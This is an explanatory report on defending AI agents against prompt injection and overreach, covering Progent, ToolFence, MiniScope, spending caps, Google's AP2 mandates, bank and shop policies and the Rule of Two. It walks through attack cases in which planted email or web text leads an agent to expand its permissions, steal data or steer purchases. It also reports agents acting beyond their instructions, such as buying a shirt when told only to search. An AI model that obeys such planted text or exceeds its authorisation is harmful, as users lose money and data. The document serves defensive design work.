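The solver cannot distinguish the request at step 2 from the one at step 4. In both cases an email has led the model to request more permissions, and the solver shows only that the request would expand them. An approver that refuses every expansion protects the inbox but leaves the to-do list undone, while one that accepts every expansion completes the list but allows the theft whenever planted text fools the model. Progent does not remove this plumber's-email problem, but it does identify the few changes that need someone's judgment and safely lets the rest through.

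As a further precaution, the model decides whether the result of a call could justify a change to the policy before it reads that result, using only the user's request and the call itself. If the agent has just sent an email, for example, the policy needs no update, so text in the result cannot cause one.

### What Progent prevents and what it costs

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a suite with ten kinds of agent, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. In both tests, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a user who agrees to everything.

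The current version of the paper shows usefulness only in charts, but an earlier version gives the figures in tables. The two versions also count attacks differently. The current one leaves out 20 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker only wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel.

| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success, all 629 cases | Attack success without the hotel cases |
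|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Progent, first policy only | 70.1% | 57.2% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Progent, all updates accepted | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Tool filter | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% | not given |

The first policy provides nearly all of the protection, while the updates mainly help the agent complete more tasks. The agent completed 77 of the 97 ordinary tasks without a defence, 68 with the first policy alone and 74 with updates. The three-task difference between updates and no defence comes from a single run and could easily be chance. Most of the change came from the Slack setting, where tasks often depend on a name or link that the agent finds only while working. The agent completed 20 of the 21 Slack tasks without a defence, 13 under the first policy and 19 with updates.

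The 1.0% understates the risk of accepting every update, because GPT-4o wrote these policies fairly well. In the earlier version's tables, when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the policies for the same agent, attack success in Slack was 0% under its first policies and 35.2% once it could update them, apparently without approval. (The current version reports less than 5% with every policy-writing model tested.) With GPT-4o, attack success in banking also rose, from 2.8% to 12.5%, when the attacker's text urged the updating model to permit the attacker's call.

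When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to 0%. That result depends on the reviewer noticing every bad rule, and the section on confirmation covers how well people do this. Only 6% of updates were expansions, but a task can involve several updates. If each task had five, and expansions were spread evenly, about a quarter of tasks would interrupt the user at least once to review an expansion.

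Newer models carry out fewer attacks even without a defense, so Progent, like the tool filter, has fewer to prevent. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 6.8% of the attacks with no defense and 0.5% with Progent.

These figures are also little evidence of how a defence would handle calls that nobody tried. During an ordinary run, a defence judges only the calls the agent proposes, so a policy that lets the agent email anyone looks as good as one that allows only one recipient. *Ajar* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, which is to pause a task at various points, check which of several possible next calls the defence would allow, and compare the results with what the task needs.

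### Why the tool filter's cost varies

Shi and colleagues found that AgentDojo's tool filter reduced the number of completed tasks from 77 to 64, which they attribute to the filter's bluntness. But Shavit counted the completed tasks in AgentDojo's published runs and found no loss.

The filtered agent performed similarly in the two evaluations, completing 66.0% of tasks in the first and 69.7% in the second. The results differed more for the agent without a filter, which completed 79.4% and 67.1%. Shi and colleagues used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, probably a later one than the published runs used. An agent that can complete more tasks can fail more of them when a tool is missing, while a weaker agent may gain about as much from a short, clear list of tools as it loses from the missing ones.

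But the starting level can't be the whole explanation. In *ToolFence*, a filter lowered the benign utility of Alibaba's Qwen3-max from 66.3% to 48.3%, and that agent started no stronger than the one in the published runs.

Part of the difference between the two approaches may depend on how cautiously a model chooses tools. *Sapien* (2026) compares detailed rules with plain tool lists, both written by a model. Putting `send_email` on a list allows any email to anyone for the whole task, so the model often left it off unless the request clearly called for it. A model that can allow email to just one address has less reason to withhold the tool. *Sapien*'s detailed rules preserved more usefulness than the lists on one benchmark, but in only two of four runs on AgentDojo.

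### Who writes the rules

On ASB, rules written by hand by a security expert reduced attack success to 0%, while some attacks still succeeded against Progent's model-written rules. In most of those attacks, the attacker's tool had a name and description much like those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. The expert had that knowledge here, but experts will not always have it.

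Fixed rules can also block legitimate tasks that their writers did not foresee. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a set of rules that check where an action is directed and whether it fits the user's request. The researchers replayed the correct calls for each AgentDojo task and the calls each attacker wanted, without running an agent. The rules allowed everything needed in 91 of 97 tasks and blocked 523 of 588 attacks (88.9%). Five of the other six tasks ask the agent to invite to Slack someone whose email address appears only on a web page. The sixth asks it to change a scheduled payment, but the request uses wording the rules did not cover. The researchers did not adjust the rules to the benchmark to fix these errors, which makes the result more believable.

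A language model can write new rules for each task, as in Progent. Rules based only on the user's request can't account for what the agent will find later. Progent instructs the model to limit an argument only when the request gives a complete value for it. "Send $50 to this account number" therefore produces a tight rule, but "Pay the bill in my files" leaves the recipient unrestricted, so an attacker could change it. Generated rules can also be too strict. In *Sapien*, the model sometimes left out a reading tool that the task needed, which caused at most two more failures among 20 tasks.

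Another option is to reuse the permission groups that online services already offer instead of writing new rules. The next two parts cover a way to handle values that the request does not contain, and then these permission groups.

### Where a value comes from

ToolFence's approach to "pay the bill in my files" is to fix the source of the account number when it can't fix the number itself. Before the agent starts, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools sorts each argument into one of three kinds:

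- *Attested*: the value must match one in the request or in a trusted record.
- *Derived*: the value must appear in the output of a particular earlier call.
- *Free*: the agent may choose the value.

Changing one argument in a tool call, such as a recipient, amount or web address, can turn a legitimate action into a theft. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a certain bill. The user specified the amount, the recipient must come from the bill, and the permission covers one payment. If another message tells the agent to pay $100 to Mallory, the software blocks the payment because Mallory is not in the bill, even though the tool and the amount are right. But if Mallory can change the recipient named in the bill, the software allows the payment.

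To measure how much the argument checks contribute, the researchers removed them and kept the rest of the system. On ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while utility under attack barely changed. Limiting the agent to the right tools still let many attacks succeed, and checking the arguments stopped most of those.

ToolFence also uses a separate model to review calls that the original plan left out. Without that review, attack success stayed about the same, but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's 40.1%. Like Progent's Slack results, this suggests that a plan fixed at the start is safe enough but often too rigid.

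A payment can be wrong even when the recipient and amount are correct. In another test, the researchers collected 285 unauthorised calls, including many that reused a permission at the wrong stage or for a second time. They had added these calls deliberately, so the counts don't show how common each problem is. Checking the tool stopped 31 calls, and checking the sources of values stopped 23 more. Checks on the stage of the task and on the number of uses then stopped another 113 each. The results show that a rule which judges each call in isolation would allow repeated calls, such as a second payment of the same rent.

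The five calls that still got through all came from one banking task. The user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". Because the user is the most trusted source, no check on where a value came from can catch this.

*NOMOS* uses a stricter rule, which blocks actions on targets that the agent found only by reading. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to pay a bill, and the account number is printed in the bill. The rule blocks this payment just as it would block one planted by an attacker. It interferes more with the Slack tasks, where an ordinary request might be to summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team. This requires following a link found in a message, which is also how many of the attacks work.

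How much such rules reduce an agent's usefulness depends heavily on what they check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, each in five full runs. The first checks the origin of a call's arguments, and can still allow an action after the agent has read untrusted text. The second refuses any consequential call once the agent has read such text. Benign utility was 62.5% under the first policy and 33.2% under the second. Checking each argument's origin takes more work, but it let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks.

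### Permission groups that already exist

When a user connects an app to a Google account, Google asks whether the app may, for example, read the user's calendar. Each such permission is called a scope and covers a fixed set of operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to limit agents. Because services such as Google have already published their scopes, nobody has to write a policy for each task.

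MiniScope's software first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope below another if its operations are a subset of the other's. Scope names don't reliably indicate this order. In Microsoft Outlook, for example, `Mail.Read` is not below `Mail.ReadWrite`, despite their names.

The agent then submits a plan, and the software finds the smallest set of scopes that is enough to carry it out. This is an integer programming problem, in which each variable must be a whole number. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the software selects scope *v* and 0 if it does not. The software minimises

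Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would be simpler, but it can allow more operations than necessary. Suppose a plan needs two operations. One scope covers the first operation and two others, and a different scope covers the second and two others, so together they allow six operations. A third scope that covers both needed operations and only two others would allow four, although it is not the narrowest for either call. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one branch of the hierarchy.

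If the plan needs scopes that the user has not yet granted, the software asks for them. It then checks each call against the granted scopes and keeps the account credentials away from the agent. These steps added 1% to 6% to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same plans and the full list of scopes. The requests were synthetic but covered ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Commercial models made the optimal choice 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. The size of the models' errors is more informative, because the solver's own formula defines which choice is optimal. GPT-5's choices allowed only 3% to 12% more operations than necessary on average. In the hardest setting, which combined several services, the open model Qwen3-30B allowed more than twice as many operations as necessary.

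People also grant agents more permissions than they need. Zhu and colleagues examined nine of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and six requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although its interface offered only reading. An operator can remove such permissions without making the agent less useful.

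But scopes are much coarser than argument rules. Once the user has granted permission to send email, MiniScope does not limit who receives it. Zhu and colleagues suggest finer limits, such as allowing access to only one Slack channel, but leave them optional because detailed permission requests could tire users.

The solver also works from the agent's plan. If a planted instruction has added a theft to the plan, the solver will find the smallest set of permissions that makes the theft possible, and the user has to notice and refuse. The user won't get that chance if they granted those permissions earlier.

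### Effects missing from a tool's description

Argument rules rely on a tool doing only what its description says. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tool that does more. `write_file(path, content)` is described as writing content to a file, but its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a statistics service. A rule on `path` can limit writes to the user's project folder, but no rule on `path` or `content` can allow a write and stop the reporting, because neither argument controls whether the report is sent.

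The same problem affects withholding. An operator who leaves an agent only its "read-only" tools is trusting somebody's description of them.

Adam and colleagues propose checking the tool's code instead. A program analyses the code without running it and lists the kinds of effect it can have, such as writing files or using the network. Because the analysis must allow for every possible input, it would report that `write_file` can write anywhere. The tool would then fail a policy that permits writing only in the project folder. The tool's developers therefore wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which compares the actual file or web address with the limits for that call. The analysis then confirms that every effect is sandboxed and that the code cannot change the limits.

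The test of this approach covered three programming scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, an agent copies a settings file into a project and publishes the project online. This is fine unless the file contains a secret key, in which case two calls that are each acceptable on their own together leak the key. Analysis and sandboxes together gave the right result in all six cases, and analysis alone did so in five. A single fixed sandbox around all the tools gave the right result in three, no better than having no protection.

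The system's designers wrote the six cases, so the cases are more a demonstration than a test. The prototype works only on tools written in the programming language Rust, and it assumes that someone has supplied a correct policy. If a tool runs on another company's computers, the user also needs proof that the company is running the analysed code. For now, operators have to understand a tool well to write reliable argument rules for it.

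### Harm within permitted calls

Even with accurate descriptions and well-written rules, an agent can do harm by choosing badly among the calls it is allowed to make. For example, AgentDojo's planted hotel recommendation is only text, and if the agent then books the room for less than the user's limit of $200 a night, the booking breaks no rule either.

Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't defend against such attacks. When they counted all 629 AgentDojo cases, 14 attacks succeeded against Progent, eight of them in the travel setting. They now leave out the 20 hotel cases and report a success rate of 1.0%, which is six of the remaining 609. The drop from 14 to six would be consistent with all eight travel successes being hotel recommendations. If so, more than half of the attacks that beat Progent did so without a forbidden call.

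The results in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* show a similar weakness. Its rules blocked 238 of 240 attacks in the workspace setting but only 79 of 120 in travel, where some attackers wanted the agent to post a hotel review or create a calendar event. The harm is in what the review or event says, which the rules did not examine. Neither action sends anything to a suspicious address. An email agent whose rules allow it to write only to Dana has the same problem, because it can still send Dana a false message or another client's figures.

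A rule can still limit how bad the choice is. With a limit of $200 a night, a manipulated agent might book the worst hotel under $200, but it can't book one for $900. The operator could tighten the rule by naming the hotel, but a user who asks for a recommendation doesn't yet know which hotel to name.

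## Spending caps and signed payment authority

A spending cap is an upper limit on what an agent may pay, per purchase or in total over a period. It works the same way whether the agent made a mistake, overreached or obeyed an attacker. A limit of $200 a night restricts each hotel booking, but a manipulated agent could still make thirty bookings. To limit the total, software has to add up what the agent has already spent, as in Park and Sandhu's example of prepaid credit.

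### Kinds of cap

| Kind of cap | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | No purchase above $60 | Any number of $60 purchases |
| Cumulative | $300 in total, until the user renews it | One bad purchase of $300 |
| Per period | $300 in each calendar month | Another $300 next month |
| Per merchant or category | $100 at any one shop, or groceries only | Spending spread over many shops, or a gift card from a supermarket |
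| Funded balance | A separate account holding $300 | The loss of the whole balance, or more if the account refills itself |

Suppose the shopping agent's user sets a cap of $60 per purchase and no other limit. An attacker takes control of the agent, which makes 50 purchases at $60 each before anyone notices. The user loses $3,000, although every purchase was within the cap. If the user had also set a cap of $300 a month, the software would have refused the sixth purchase, and the month's loss would have stopped at $300. In general,

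loss ≤ min(*n* × *p*, *C*),

where *p* is the cap per purchase, *n* is the number of purchases before someone stops the agent, and *C* is the cumulative cap. The user can't know *n* in advance, and an attacker will try to make it large. Only *C* gives the user a figure to rely on.

The cap per purchase is still worth having, because with only the monthly cap, a thief could take the whole $300 in one payment. With both caps, the thief needs five payments, and a user who gets an alert for each one might stop the agent after losing $60.

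A $300 monthly cap limits only each month's loss, so if nobody notices the theft for a year, the loss can reach $3,600. If the count restarts on the first of the month, the agent can also spend $300 on the 31st and another $300 the next day. A limit on spending in any 30 consecutive days prevents this.

A monthly cap limits theft, but it limits ordinary shopping by the same amount. A $300 cap blocks few purchases for someone who spends about $250 every month. Someone who spends $100 in most months and $900 in December has to remember to change the cap, or else choose between one that blocks the December shopping and one that exposes $900 to theft every month. A theft that reaches the cap also stops the agent from buying anything else that month.

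The software that enforces a spending cap should set money aside when it approves a purchase and return it if the payment fails. Otherwise, simultaneous purchases can exceed the cap. Suppose an agent has spent $250 of a $300 cap and proposes two $50 purchases at once. If the software checks both before recording either, both pass and the total reaches $350.

A funded balance avoids most of this counting, because the bank refuses a payment that the account can't cover. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, recommends a dedicated checking account with a limited balance. The balance is a firm limit only if the account has no overdraft or automatic top-up.

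### The Agent Payments Protocol

A cap limits how much an agent can spend but doesn't show a shop that the user authorised the purchase. Online payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent clicks instead, the shop can't be sure that the user authorised it to buy or that the order is what the user wanted.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is Google's open standard for such purchases. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone alters the record. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

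- The *shopping agent* finds products, assembles the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The *merchant* supplies the goods and is responsible for the prices and stock.
- The *credential provider* supplies the means of payment, as a digital wallet does.
- The *merchant's payment processor* handles the payment.
- The *trusted surface* is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

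One company may fill several of these roles, in which case it takes on the duties of each.

Every purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the basket, a short code computed from its contents. If someone replaced a $38 filter with a $380 coffee machine, the new basket's hash would not match the one in the mandates.

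When the user is present, they approve the finished basket:

1. The agent assembles the basket, and the merchant returns a signed record of it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The user sees the items and the payment there, and approves them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment credential.
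5. The agent gives the merchant this credential and the checkout mandate. The merchant compares the mandate with the basket it signed, then asks its processor to take the payment.
6. The agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment.

When the user is absent, they can't approve a basket that doesn't exist yet. They approve limits on it instead, in what AP2 calls an open mandate. For example, the user might want a replacement filter for a certain machine, for under $40, by Friday:

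1. The agent drafts open checkout and payment mandates containing these limits, and the user approves them on the trusted surface.
2. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so another program can't use a stolen copy. It should also have an expiry time, as early as the task allows.
3. The agent finds a filter for $38, and the merchant signs the basket.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this one basket and signs them with its own key.
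5. It presents the open and closed mandates together, and the other parties check that the purchase fits the limits.

### Who checks each limit

| Who checks | What they check for every purchase | What they also check when the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout mandate is valid and matches the signed basket | The basket fits the limits in the open checkout mandate |
| Credential provider, and the card network where it takes part | The payment mandate is valid | The payment fits the limits in the open payment mandate |
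| Payment processor | The payment credential is for this basket | No further check |

AP2 requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, even if a merchant uses a language model to communicate with the agent. Otherwise a persuasive message might lead the merchant's model to accept a basket that breaks the limits.

The agent shows each party only the limits that party needs to check. This protects the user's privacy and may also save money. If the $40 ceiling appears only in the payment mandate, the shop doesn't learn how much the user was willing to pay, so it can't use that figure to raise the price of a $38 filter to $39.99.

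The merchant checks whether the goods are the right ones, but it also profits from the sale. A careless or dishonest merchant could skip the check. The mandates and receipts remain after the purchase, though, so someone settling a dispute can repeat the check and see whether the merchant should have refused the sale.

A merchant also can't enforce a cap on total spending, because it sees only its own sales. If the user wants to limit spending to $300 a month across all shops, someone who sees every payment, such as the credential provider, has to check the total. If the user pays through two providers, each with its own $300 cap, the agent can spend $600.

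### One purchase per mandate

An agent could use an open mandate for one filter under $40 to buy fifty. It could present the mandate at one shop, sign a closed mandate for a $38 filter, and then do the same at 49 others. Each shop would see a valid mandate and a basket that fits it, and the user would owe $1,900. A cap per purchase with no cumulative cap has the same problem.

AP2 therefore forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the previous one. If the first shop is out of stock and rejects the purchase, the agent may try a second shop, but if the first shop accepts, the agent has used up its authority.

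But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent may ignore it. A credential provider could enforce the rule by recording which open mandates it has accepted and refusing to release money for the same one twice. That works only if all the payments go through the same provider or if providers share their records.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

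AP2 allows language models in the shopping agent and in the systems of merchants, credential providers and payment processors, but not in the trusted surface, the screen where the user approves a purchase. If a model ran that screen, text on a product page could influence it to show a $38 filter while the user signed a mandate for a $380 coffee machine. The signature would be genuine, and every later check would pass, because those checks compare the purchase with the mandate, not with what the user thought they were approving.

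An agent must not be able to raise any of its own spending limits. If it can change a $60 cap, for example, it is limited only by the highest value it can set.

An agent should not be able to raise its own spending cap, reset the running total, or pay with a saved card that doesn't count towards the cap. An agent signed in to a shop with the customer's own password can raise the cap in the account settings, as the customer could. If the shop emails a code to confirm the change, an agent that reads the inbox can find the code.

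It is usually safe to let an agent lower its own spending cap. A hijacked agent might set the cap to zero, but then the user loses only the use of the agent until they restore the cap. For the same reason, Progent, the system of argument rules described earlier, accepts changes that only remove permissions.

ChatGPT Wallet hides the card details from the agent and requires an approval that the agent can't give. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, which stands in for the real card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI built the system with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card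 details, so the agent can't enter the card number on another website.

### How shops and wallets limit agents

Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which launched Wallet in November, expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. This would move Wallet from AP2's arrangement for users who are present toward the one for users who are absent.

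On 21 October, Walmart announced Agent Profiles in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) and said it planned to launch them within a month. The profiles will let customers either require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy up to a spending limit, and customers can delete them at any time, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Walmart's example limits are $50, $100 and $200.

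Rijo (2026) notes in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* that Walmart did not say whether the spending limit customers set applies per order, per day or per month. An agent with a $50 limit per order could spend $2,500 over 50 orders, whereas a monthly limit would cap the total at $50 a month. Customers can't tell how much is at risk until Walmart specifies this.

Until now, an agent shopping at Walmart has signed in as the customer, so the order history has mixed the agent's purchases with the customer's own. A shop can't apply a cap to the agent alone unless it can tell their purchases apart. A separate profile lets the shop count the agent's purchases and lets the customer see them. Under Walmart's plan, the agent never receives the customer's card number.

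Amazon doesn't let outside agents make purchases. It blocked Meta's agent Muse in September, and in November 2025 it sued the startup Perplexity, accusing it of secretly making purchases through a browser agent. Amazon also promotes its own shopping agents, so the ban protects its business as well as its customers and isn't good evidence that spending limits can't work in a shop.

### Why banks withhold transfers

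Banks have mostly let outside agents view accounts but not make payments. In one week of October, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said that outside agents cannot move customer money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They still let authorised connections read balances.

Schwab uses both approaches. It blocks agents that try to log in on a client's behalf, as Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*. But it lets outside models look up balances and research through a dedicated connection with no transfer function, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. An agent using that connection can help a client review their savings but can't move the money, even under prompt injection.

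The banks' difficulty is partly the one Walmart had with shared logins. When a customer gives an agent their password, many banks can't tell whether the customer directed what happens in the account, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. One bank executive told her that they struggle to distinguish one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that has gained access without permission. Some banks have also tracked agents contacting call centres, or apparently acting independently of the user's instructions. (A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, though her sources say it has begun blocking outside agents.)

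A bank could in principle copy Walmart by giving each agent its own identity and a spending limit of, say, $100 a month. The agent could then pay a small bill without putting the customer's savings at risk. Several executives told Mills they see the need for a middle ground, but being too permissive is too risky for now, they said.

This seems reasonable for transfers from a main account, at least until banks can identify agents. The possible loss is much larger than at a shop with a $50 limit, and returning an unwanted coffee machine is easier than recovering money from a thief's account. But the banks also have commercial reasons to restrict outside agents. JPMorgan and Schwab are both introducing their own automated services.

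### Bad purchases within the limit

A spending cap can't prevent a bad purchase that falls within the limit, such as a $38 filter that doesn't fit the machine. AP2 could catch the mistake if the user's mandate named the right part number and the shop's basket listed the filter's part number.

Manipulated choices are harder to catch. Suppose two filters fit the machine, one for $15 and one for $55, and text on a product page persuades the agent to buy the expensive one. The purchase is within the cap and matches the description, but the user overpays by $40. A seller who can influence agents has reason to price just below the limits people commonly set.

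Subscriptions can turn one approved payment into many. A free trial might become a $30 monthly charge, which stays under a $60 cap per purchase. A monthly cap limits total spending only if it counts renewals, and the agent's software may have no record of them if the shop keeps the card details and charges the card directly. A payment credential that works for only one basket prevents the shop from reusing it, but the basket itself can contain a subscription, so the user's limits should state whether the agent may agree to recurring charges.

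Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, gives a larger example in an opinion article, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026). A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is not what the family wanted.

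Wagman thinks requiring approval for every purchase will not last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". She wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they would reject, and instructions such as to ask before booking anything nonrefundable.

Some of this would fit into AP2, which lets developers define new kinds of limit if each has a fixed data format and an exact method for checking it. "Nothing nonrefundable" qualifies if the merchant's basket shows whether each booking is refundable. "Near the beach" would have to become something like "within one kilometre of the beach", and the user would have to think of it beforehand. "Somewhere the children will enjoy" has no obvious equivalent. Wagman is right that mandates could express more than a price, but the agent would still have to use its judgment for a good part of what people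 want from a holiday.

She also argues for a duty of loyalty, which would require agents to serve their users' interests and disclose paid influence. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. If the company behind an agent earned money from merchants, it would have a reason to steer users towards the $55 filter, and a spending cap would not reveal the steering.

For some tasks, the right spending limit is zero. Luitel describes such a case in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (The Conversation, 2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. Weeks earlier, the user may have given the agent standing permission to use the shop, so the shop accepts the order. The shop doesn't receive the instruction not to buy, which stays in the agent provider's systems.

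A $30 cap would not have prevented the order. Withholding every means of buying for this task would have prevented it without hindering the user, who had asked only for a search. A shop that required an AP2 mandate for every agent purchase would also have refused the order, because the user had not signed one.

### Who bears the loss

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user will probably bear the loss unless the shop accepts a return. Painter told Kiplinger that if a customer authorises an AI to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility". The article compares using an agent to giving another person a credit card. Painter is only one executive, and his company sells identity checks. But JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, also said that customers who authorise an agent must bear the responsibility, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news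 site 东方财富网.

According to the same report, no US federal law fully settles how responsibility is divided among an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI labs should not receive immunity, and that holding developers responsible for their products was the best way to ensure safety. Schwab's chief executive cited uncertainty about liability as his reason for blocking outside agents, so it is already limiting what agents can do. Bank of America is working on liability rules with agent developers.

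Existing card protections cover only part of the problem. Wallet preserves them for eligible disputes, such as when a filter arrives broken. But if the filter arrives undamaged and doesn't fit because the agent misread the request, the merchant has done nothing wrong, and it is unclear who should pay. According to Kiplinger, American Express is currently the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

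Signed mandates make such disputes easier to investigate. If the mandate named the right part and the merchant accepted a basket with the wrong one, the records point to the merchant's check. If the mandate named the wrong part, they point to the agent that drafted it or the user who approved it. AP2 provides this evidence but does not cover the rules for resolving disputes.

The evidence is much weaker without a shared record. In Luitel's example, the shop can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. Luitel argues that the provider should turn the request into limits that other companies can check, have the user approve them, and link those limits to every later step in records that reveal tampering.

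Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the shop, the agent's provider and the payment service, which Luitel's shirt buyer needs.

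Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays for losses, for example by assigning each kind to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. When the card industry moved to chip cards, it similarly made the party that had not adopted the chip bear certain counterfeit-fraud losses, which gave shops and banks a reason to upgrade. The principle seems sound, but it is harder to apply to agents, because whether an instruction was ambiguous or a model misread it is harder to establish than whether a shop had a chip reader. Until there is a clear rule, users should set the cumulative cap no higher than what they can afford to lose.

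## Filtered channels for reading and sending

A spending cap works because money can be counted. Leaks are much harder to cap, since a single email containing a password-reset code can let someone take over the user's account. Developers can instead control whom an email agent writes to and what it reads. A filtered channel is a route for reading or sending information that allows only approved recipients, sources or content.

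### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The email agent reads a private inbox, strangers can put text into that inbox, and `send_email` can carry text out of it. The software developer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), warns that an agent with all three of these features can let an attacker steal the user's data. The attacker needs all three, so removing any one prevents this kind of theft, even if the agent is still easy to fool.

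Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turns the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule applies to more than data theft. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act without supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from another reliable check. An agent may also switch properties partway through. For example, it could browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

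Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run without any sensitive data, for instance in a test environment, which removes B but greatly limits what it can do. Finally, it could send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft, which Meta counts as removing C.

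Filtering lets an assistant keep reading email from trusted senders or sending it to trusted recipients, instead of removing either power altogether. It protects the user only as well as the filter works. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blogger's commentary with the same title as Meta's post, says the big problem is telling untrusted email from the rest of the inbox. Mail servers can often verify the sender's address, but a trusted friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of their email account.

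Willison praised the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as safe. An agent with that combination can do harm even without private data. Suppose an agent with no inbox access reads messages from a company's public contact form and replies from the company's address. An instruction planted in a message could make it send phishing links from that address.

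Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may write and communicate freely only where nothing important to the user's security is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. By this definition, the contact-form agent has all three properties, because the company's mail account is a sensitive system. Meta also relabeled the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

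This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer has to judge which of the agent's accounts and tools could hurt somebody, not just whether it reads private data. Most useful accounts and tools could, so in practice an agent that reads strangers' text and can change anything important will need a filter or supervision, whether or not it sees private data.

### Five limits on sending

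The limits below run roughly from strict to loose.

| Limit | Answering a customer | Forwarding an invoice to the accountant | Writing to a new contact | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | The user sends it | The user sends it | The user sends it | The user sends a bad draft without reading it |
| Reply only to the sender | Works | Fails | Fails | An attacker who writes in can get a reply |
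| Approved recipients | Works for customers on the list | Works | Fails until the user adds the address | An approved person gets false or confidential text |
| Approved domains | Works for customers at approved companies | Works | Works only at an approved company | Any mailbox at the domain can receive the text |
| Checks on content and attachments | Usually works | May fail, because invoices contain bank details | Usually works | Reworded secrets pass the check |

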